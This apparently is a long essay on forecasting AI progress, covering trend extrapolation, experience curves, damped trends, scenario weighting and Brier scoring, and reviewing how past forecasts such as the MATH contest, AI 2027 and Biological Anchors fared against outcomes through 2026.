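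Erdil also critiques an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In the estimate, about 20% of tasks, by wages, are exposed to language models, and automating 23% of those would be cost-effective, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Labour makes up half the cost of these tasks, so saving 30% of it cuts their total cost by 15% and raises productivity by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%. The calculation is sound if AI stays limited to the tasks it could do when others estimated the inputs. If the exposed share rose to 60% and automating half of those tasks were cost-effective, the same formula would give 5.3%.

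To forecast abilities that AI lacks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person has used about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers already train AI with more than that, but they lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain. Evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. Erdil guesses that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in their search so far, and assumes that they are equally likely to find such an algorithm during each further tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of success. He halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with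 more computing power.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is a ceiling set by thermodynamics, and if evolution needed only 10⁴⁰, the upper estimate rises from 20% to 30%. Someone who thinks the search can't succeed before 10³⁵ would put the chance by 2030 at zero. The calculation is still more informative than a flat line through zero scores, because it shows which quantities people would have to argue about.

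Erdil's evidence against extrapolation is weaker than it looks, because two of his main examples didn't extend a measured curve. One is a 2013 study's claim that computers need explicit rules, and the other is a later book's description of AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction. They show the danger of assuming that future AI will resemble present AI, which is different from projecting a test score. The brain-based method has no real track record. Its most famous forecast, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be checked yet.

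Erdil's approach also suggests an order in which abilities will arrive. Human sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while scientific reasoning had hardly any time to evolve, so people should have less of a head start in science. AI systems have since proved new theorems, while the estimated time horizon for making coffee was far shorter than for programming. These results fit the suggested order, but AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when Erdil wrote. A simpler account, that developers make most progress where a computer can check the answers, predicts the same order. To tell the two accounts apart, a forecaster needs tasks for which they predict different results, such as scientific judgement that no program can grade.

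### Why straight lines often continue

In *Straight lines on graphs*, METR staff member joelbkr defends trend lines by saying that most people come to trust them only after seeing them predict AI progress better than their own guesses. METR has found similar growth rates in different fields. As a starting assumption, the essay extends this pattern to abilities such as writing and research judgement, with a doubling every three to seven months.

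The essay counts only about 20 effective data points for METR's time horizon and suggests that the recent acceleration may partly be due to test tasks becoming more like the tasks developers train on. It also describes a model, built with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, in which slower growth in computing power substantially delays later milestones. joelbkr now thinks that AI may reach remarkable milestones before any such slowdown takes effect. Although joelbkr defends extrapolating straight lines, this view also relies on a claim about what drives progress.

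A broader argument for projecting trends is that people who study one method of improvement can see its limit but can't see what will replace it. Forecasters correctly predicted that propellers, or a particular way of shrinking transistors, would reach their limits, but overall performance kept improving anyway. This argument justifies projecting a trend only if the incentive to improve outlasts each method and replacements arrive soon enough to prevent a long gap.

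The incentive often does last, but the next driver may arrive late. If each driver provides five years of growth and its replacement takes another five to appear, the long-run rate is half the rate during the growth years. A forecast for the next five years could then be completely wrong, even if a new driver always arrives eventually. The jet came within seven years of Wendel's flight, during a war in which governments paid for almost anything that flew faster, but no successor to the SR-71 has appeared in half a century.

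A trend is more likely to continue if several methods could replace the one now driving it. If five methods each have an independent 30% chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But if all five depend on the same investors, who have a 40% chance of losing interest, that chance falls to 50%. Past examples of successful replacement are also a biased sample, because people remember the trends that lasted. Spain's economy grew every year from 1994 to 2008, then shrank and took until about 2017 to return to its earlier size. World population growth slowed after the 1960s, and no new driver restored it.

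### How high must the line go?

One can object to extrapolation and still expect the trend to continue. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, accepts that a steady line often continues for another year or two. It argues that nobody knows which point on the line brings which ability. For example, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen smoothly, but nobody could have used it to calculate how well a future model would play chess.

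This argument works only if the measure is distant from the ability and the relation between them is unknown in advance. Both conditions hold for perplexity and an ability that no model has shown. They hold less well for a measure made up of the work in question. For example, if successive models fix 10%, 20% and 35% of a company's bugs as their scores rise, the company can estimate the score at which a model will fix half of them. So, like Erdil's argument, this one is good for abilities that have not yet appeared, but it is weak for abilities that are already improving.

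Even when the relation between a measure and an ability is unknown, the measure's trend can help forecast when the ability will appear. Suppose that the measure doubles exactly every six months and that the ability will appear during one of the next ten doublings, each equally likely. The ability then has a 20% chance of appearing within a year and a 50% chance within two and a half. If the measure doubled only every two years, those chances would be 5% and 12.5%. The trend converts uncertainty about the required level into a range of dates, and a faster trend makes the whole range earlier. Measuring the slope more precisely doesn't narrow that range. The argument also gives no reason to think that a dangerous ability is near, since the required level could be far above the present one.

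### Does knowing the cause improve the forecast?

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, noticed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In Wright's law,

cost = C × Q^ω,

Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit is CQ^ω, where Q is cumulative production, C is the cost of the first unit and ω is a negative number. For solar panels ω is about −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23%. Under Moore's law, in the broad sense used by cost researchers, cost falls exponentially with time alone. If experience causes improvement, Wright's law should forecast better than Moore's.

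Wright's law has only a small advantage over Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws on the histories of 62 technologies, and Wright's law ranked first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, using the true future production for Wright's law, which no real forecaster would know. Wright's law was still only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

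Lafond and colleagues explain how Wright's law can lead to Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so good and bad years barely affect its growth rate. The yearly growth of isopropyl alcohol production varied by about seven percentage points, but that of the running total varied by only 0.2. When cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r every year, which is Moore's law. For solar panels, ω was −0.38 and r was 0.318, which gives a yearly change of −0.121, the same as the trend in the data.

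The laws give different forecasts when production departs from its old path, which is also when a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology most needs a forecast. Wright's law can provide one only if increasing production itself lowers cost. Falling prices also increase production, because people buy more, and Lafond and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

The forecaster must also project production. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) predicts that the average cost of sending a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the payload launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Its cautious version uses the growth rate from the past 30 years and its optimistic version uses the rate from the past ten, so the forecast still depends on the choice of trend window. It also depends on the form of the law. For electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water,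 *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that projections with the same learning rate can differ materially, depending on whether experience spreads between countries and designs.

### Experts against simple models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One kind came from experts and the other from simple models based on Wright's and Moore's laws. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, the Italian research centre where one of the team worked.

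Forecasts from experts and from models were both too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so the six results are not independent, and they warn against generalising to other fields. Their longest forecasts covered ten years. The comparison required cost records, and where none exist, experts may be the only source of a forecast.

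Experts gave ranges that were too narrow, which is probably the most useful finding for other fields. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports the same overconfidence in earlier reviews. Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. If he is right, asking more experts won't help much, because they all risk the same ridicule.

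### Solar forecasts that stayed flat

In 2000 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar power by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025 alone (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), which is 18 gigawatts every 11 days.

The IEA kept making the same kind of error in its solar projections. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra in which the agency's main scenario shows yearly additions staying flat from the year of publication. In each new edition, the projected additions started from a higher level and stayed flat again.

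Koomey, an energy researcher, argues that the projection was internally inconsistent even if it is read as a scenario with roughly constant policies rather than a forecast. Twenty years of steady installation would make panels much cheaper, which should lead people to buy more. And if policy had caused the earlier growth, continuing the policy should have continued the growth. Commercial forecasters, who were trying to predict actual installations, were also too low. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, but PV Tech notes that they had reached about 135 by 2020.

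Specific causes can point to a slowdown that a fitted curve, or the IEA's record of forecasting too low, would not suggest. In October 2025 the IEA expected solar additions to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, and this time it gave policy changes in China and the United States as causes (pv magazine, *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, 2025). In November 2026 the consultancy GlobalData forecast the first yearly fall since 2018, partly for the same reasons (Power Technology, *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*, 2026).

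The IEA expects about 3,600 gigawatts of new solar power between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 a year, the same as in 2025, according to Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). The world had installed roughly 3,000 gigawatts by the end of 2025, so the total would reach 6,600, a little over one doubling. If the IEA is right, the predictions of Wright's and Moore's laws will finally diverge. With the figures from Lafond and colleagues, Wright's law predicts that panels will become about 26% cheaper in those six years, and Moore's law predicts 52%.

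### Damping the trend

A forecaster who expects a trend to weaken but doesn't know when can build the doubt into the projection. Gardner and McKenzie introduced the damped trend for this purpose. If ℓ is the current level, b is the current change per period and φ is a number between 0 and 1, the forecast h periods ahead is

ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b.

With φ at 1, the damped forecast is a straight line. With φ at 0.9, the next period adds 90% of the current change, the one after adds 81%, and all future periods together add nine times the current change. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) describes a version in which φ is the probability that the trend continues from one period to the next. The damped forecast is then the average of the forecasts for all the dates on which the trend might stop.

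For exponential growth, ℓ and b should be logarithms. The table starts from a five-hour time horizon that has been doubling every six months, with φ applied once every six months.

| φ | In two years | In four years | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 1,280 hours | none |
| 0.95 | 58 hours | 420 hours | 2.6 million hours |
| 0.9 | 43 hours | 175 hours | 2,560 hours |

The damped-trend method has a good record in Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, which compare methods on large collections of real data. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested it on 1,001 series from one competition. Its average error was 16.2%, against 18.1% for a straight-line trend, and its advantage was larger for forecasts further ahead. In a later competition with 3,003 series, the fitting procedure chose some damping for 70% to 84% of the series, depending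 on how the procedure was initialized.

Most of those series recorded things like company sales and economic statistics, and many were monthly. Damping barely improved forecasts for the 20 yearly series in the 1985 study, most of which had strong trends. Another system in that competition damped every trend, and its forecasts fell well below the strong trends. Evidence from technology is mixed. Farmer and Lafond's longest projections tended to be too optimistic, which favours damping, but in the comparison by Meng and colleagues even undamped trends were too cautious. A φ slightly below 1 is a reasonable default for a long forecast. A few years of AI data can't determine its value, and the table shows how much the choice between 0.9 and 0.95 matters.

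### Weighing scenarios

A damped trend gives a single path that may match none of the likely outcomes. If progress will either continue at full speed or nearly stop, the average of the two is an unlikely result. A weighted mixture, like the one for the curves fitted to METR's data, keeps the possibilities apart, and here the weights can come from causes. The same five-hour horizon needs about five doublings to reach a working month. With invented weights and chances, a forecast for the next three years could look like this:

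| Scenario | Weight | Chance of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Present drivers last | 45% | 75% |
| The main driver runs out within a year and nothing replaces it | 35% | 10% |
| A new driver speeds progress up | 15% | 95% |
| Something else | 5% | 40% |

Multiplying each weight by its chance and adding the results gives 54%. The forecaster can then see which disagreements matter. Moving ten points of weight from the first row to the second lowers the total by 6.5 points, while doubling the weight of "something else" by taking the added weight from the first row lowers it by less than two.

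New evidence changes the scenarios' weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose developers unexpectedly cut their spending, and such a cut was four times as likely if the main driver was running out as in any other scenario. The weight of that scenario would rise from 35% to 68%, and the overall chance would fall to 31%, before the next model's test score came in.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to spend less time on exact probabilities. It recommends preparing for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, and deciding in advance which observations will trigger a change of plan. One of its triggers is an AI system completing software projects that take several weeks. Language models drafted most of the report under researchers' direction.

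Planners still have to estimate how likely each scenario is, because nobody can afford to prepare for everything, but the estimates can often be very rough. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $30 million loss in one scenario, it is worth buying if that scenario has more than about a 3% chance. Two planners who put the chance at 10% and 40% should both buy it.

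## How well have forecasters judged AI progress?

Rough percentages are enough to decide whether to take a cheap precaution, but for expensive decisions it matters which forecasters are more reliable. To find out, we have to score their past forecasts against what happened.

The usual measure comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the error is

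(p − o)².

The Brier score is the average of these errors over many questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would do that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average to a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. But three questions about one company's decisions are far too few to judge forecasters by.

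The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected error from stating p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. No forecaster can reduce the second term, which depends on how predictable the event is. A score of 0.1 might be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same questions or are adjusted for difficulty.

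ForecastBench, a test of how well language models forecast, makes such an adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs the test, gave GPT-4 a score of 0.131. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released two years later. It also reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, were still modestly ahead.

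### Why resolved forecasts count for more

A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known. Even ForecastBench has scores for only a fraction of its questions, mostly the shortest-term ones, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Scores also take time to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives every event a 60% chance, another gives each 30%, and 60% is the correct probability. Each outcome adds on average about 0.8 decibans of evidence in favour of the first forecaster, so it takes about twelve independent questions to favour them by ten to one. A forecast of human-level AI in 2050 hasn't yet added any evidence, because its outcome isn't known.

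Distant forecasts are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. The wording of the question probably had a large effect.

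Some important forecasts will resolve soon but won't be easy to score. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but gave no probability, so its forecast can't receive a Brier score. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, which can be scored, but it first had to define "powerful AI" precisely enough to test.

### Mathematics arrives early

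In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time could solve about 7% of them. Forecasters expected that to rise to about 13% by the middle of 2022 and about half by 2025. Google's Minerva model solved half of the problems in June 2022, three years early.

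The forecasters also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge. But AI did slightly worse than expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems could resist pictures altered to fool them, so the contest doesn't show that people underestimate every kind of AI progress. Most of the jump in mathematics came from one model, Minerva, which was trained on a large amount of mathematical text and prompted to work step by step. Nobody could have been expected to foresee Minerva, but the forecasters could have allowed for a model like it by giving a wider range.

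The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters said 2.3%, and the AI experts said 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

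On that question, the superforecasters' error was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible. But an event with a true chance of 2.3% happens about one time in 43, so a single miss proves little. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence that the experts understood the subject better.

The Institute found the same pattern across the Olympiad question and three other benchmarks. On average, experts had given the eventual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. All four results depended on the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so they are better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate mistakes.

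### A year that forecasters mostly got right

The respondents to the AI Digest survey had already seen several such surprises, and their benchmark forecasts were much closer:

| Benchmark | Best score around the time of the survey | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
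| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests two causes for the large error in the Cybench forecasts. Some people expected the tasks to be hard but did not project the existing trend. Others thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous. This second group was predicting what developers would report as well as what models could do, and was wrong about the reporting.

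The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. OpenAI's audit found at least 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, so 88% may have been out of reach for any model that had not memorized some answers. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had found faults in only 5% to 10% of problems.

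The respondents were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half was no more accurate about the 2025 benchmarks than the half who expected it later. We therefore can't tell from one year's benchmark forecasts which half is right about 2030.

### Two problems out of fifteen

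The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

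On the official question, the forecast missed by about four years. The Institute says that the problems change over time and later sets may produce lower scores, but that its final recorded answer will be at least 33%.

The result is less certain as a measurement of ability. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's page, the test had only 15 problems, so the panel's forecast amounted to two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20. If five such models took the test and their results were independent, at least one would do so about one time in five. The reader also points out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had, so AI systems as a group had advanced less than the jump in the top score suggests.

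In 2026 the Institute's forecasters also predicted the time horizon METR would measure at the end of the year, and a model had nearly reached their figure by May. It is harder to tell how far off this forecast is, because METR's estimates for the best models were then at the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure.

### AI 2027 at two thirds of its speed

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it did. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

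If a scenario places an event T months after publication and progress runs at a fraction r of the predicted speed, the event will happen T/r months after publication. In *AI 2027*, the "takeoff" from fully automated programming to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's own estimate is later, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it also expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

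The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. Time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

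AI's effect on the speed of AI research had the lowest score, at 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the group lowering its estimate of how large the effect had been in early 2025. If the starting estimate was too high, comparing the later value with the original forecast makes progress look slower than it was.

The average also depends on how the group combines the predictions. The group preferred to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considered less informative about AI's abilities.

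In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, using 75% as its working figure. We can't tell how much closer progress had come to that pace since the earlier grading, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had turned out too high.

A scenario can turn out too fast and still have been a reasonable forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so the group should have thought slower progress was about 80% likely. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028. Most of the group had not offered 2027 as their central estimate, so readers who took the title that way misjudged the forecast.

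### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In 2025, many forecasters pushed back their dates for advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put fully automated programming about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, said many others had also moved their dates later after seeing how uneven AI's performance was.

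In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. In August the group made three separate estimates of the arrival date, based on time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three dates were similar, and the group became somewhat more confident.

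By November, AI progress had badly surprised the same forecasters. METR had found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even the forecasters' most aggressive August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

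The agreement in August was weak evidence because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods and run them through the same model. They acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

METR's finding is also much less certain than a benchmark score. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the August models were not so wrong.

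Raising a forecast and later lowering it can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives an event a 40% chance and expects the next report to change that to either 70% or 20%. The forecast is consistent only if they give the move to 70% a 40% chance, since 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40. Forecasters should expect their probabilities to change, but the average change they expect should be zero. If it isn't, they should change the forecast now.

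In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi accuses many forecasters of making this mistake in 2026 by waiting for METR to confirm what AI companies had been saying for months, and thinks some are now overreacting. The first charge has some support. TheZvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5. But the companies have an interest in making their progress sound fast, so it was reasonable to discount their claims before outsiders had seen the data.

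The median forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, also moved later, from around 2027 in early 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. Most of this shift could have occurred without forecasters learning anything about AI except that the event hadn't happened yet, so it may not reflect growing pessimism. Suppose they think the event has the same chance h of happening each year, however long they have already waited. The median wait is then always about 0.69/h years, so each year that passes without the event moves the median date a year later.

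The question also sets four unusual conditions for a single system. It has to pass a particular kind of conversation test, do well on a language puzzle and on school mathematics, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI might do far more valuable work before anyone builds and tests a system that meets all four. Over a longer period, the dates on Metaculus have moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for this kind of question have fallen from about 50 years away to about five.

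### An input that was too slow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential report usually called *Biological Anchors*. She estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. She estimated the computation required from several biological comparisons, such as the amount a human brain performs from birth to adulthood and the amount evolution performed, and weighted them because they differed enormously. She then projected how quickly computing would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much better algorithms would reduce the computation required. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the resulting date as about 2050, later revised to about 2040.

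Cotra's forecast date can't be checked yet, but some of the assumptions behind it can. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. Later work by Epoch AI on language models found that the required computation halved about every eight months.

A simplified calculation, with partly invented numbers, shows how much the speed of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose that in 2020 developers needed ten billion times more effective computing than they had, a gap of ten orders of magnitude, and that cheaper hardware and higher spending close 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, they close another 0.12 a year, and closing the whole gap takes 19 years. If they halve it every eight months, they close another 0.45 a year, and closing the gap takes 12 years.

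A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that Cotra's final date may have come from social pressure. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date sounding reasonable. Her later update listed about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so other defensible choices would have given an earlier date from the start. Scott Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress had been available for her slow estimate, and that her other inputs were more or less right.

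That study, by two OpenAI researchers, found that the computation needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, but Alexander says that rounding up would still have given much too late a date. Nobody can now test the claim about social pressure, but the mistake in method is clearer. Cotra had one study of a different task, and her forecast depended heavily on the halving time, so she needed a much wider range for it. A range from eight months to three years would have given a much earlier date a real chance.

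The report's structure made the error easy to find, whereas a forecast of only "about 2050" would have given later readers nothing to check for thirty years.

### Did progress stall after GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. Other commentators concluded that progress had stalled.

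OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half. GPT-5, released less than four months later, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. That implied a doubling time of about six months, slightly shorter than the seven months in the trend METR had published that March. The horizon had grown about 34-fold in the 29 months since GPT-4.

People could be disappointed even though progress was on trend. If the horizon doubles every six months, a new model has 1.6 times the horizon of one released four months earlier and more than 28 times the horizon of one released 29 months earlier. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users were already accustomed to most of the improvement. Years of publicity had also raised expectations so high that many people would have been disappointed whether or not progress had stalled. Judged by its likelihood ratio, their disappointment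 was therefore weak evidence of a stall.

GPT-5's score alone couldn't rule out a slowdown either, because METR's interval ran from about one hour to almost four and a half hours. Later results were much more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours in November. METR had earlier suspected that horizons were doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* explains that the evidence for this came from only six models. METR's new estimate in January 2026 supported the faster rate.

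A narrower claim, that training runs had stopped getting much larger, may have been right. The AI Futures Project thinks, though it is very unsure, that by early 2026 no company had carried out a much larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If so, the commentators mistook a pause in one method of improvement for a stall in AI as a whole.

### Mistakes that recur

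Overconfidence is the clearest recurring mistake. The MATH forecasters, Cotra's report and the August 2026 models all gave too little probability to what later happened, or to what METR thinks happened. The remedy is to widen the range of each forecast as well as move its centre. Forecasters who only shift every forecast upwards will do worse on questions like SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasters have also started from old figures. The AI Digest survey gave the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of this error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling even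 the updated figure gives $19.2 billion.

The habit of treating the latest change as permanent is harder to avoid than either of these mistakes. Many people lengthened their timelines after the disappointments of 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. Some of those changes were justified. Before making one, a forecaster can ask how likely a year like the last one would be if the old forecast were right. If the chance is one in three, the year is only modest evidence that the forecast was wrong.

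### From benchmarks to wider effects

At least one of AI's effects on the world, revenue, has come sooner than forecasters expected, as higher benchmark scores did. After the surprise of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose to more than $40 billion by August 2026, about three times its level a year earlier (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

Other effects were smaller than forecast. The survey's median respondent expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2% by the end of 2025. It rose to about 0.6%. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which it did three years earlier than he expected. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not appear. In METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine-learning experts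 expected AI to cut task times by nearly 40%, but developers took 19% longer with AI (METR's interval is 2% to 39%).

Forecasts about the AI industry can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the speed of progress. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and four as still open or too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would become less important.

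The two kinds of error differ partly because a wider effect often needs a second stage. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to learn a task in four years and businesses to take another eight to reorganize around it, for a total of 12. If AI learns the task in half the expected time, the effect arrives after ten years, only a sixth sooner. Revenue can respond much faster, because customers can start paying for a better model the day it comes out. A forecaster who has been too slow on benchmarks should shorten their estimate of the first stage and look for separate evidence about the second.

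## What does the evidence on AI progress in 2026 add up to?

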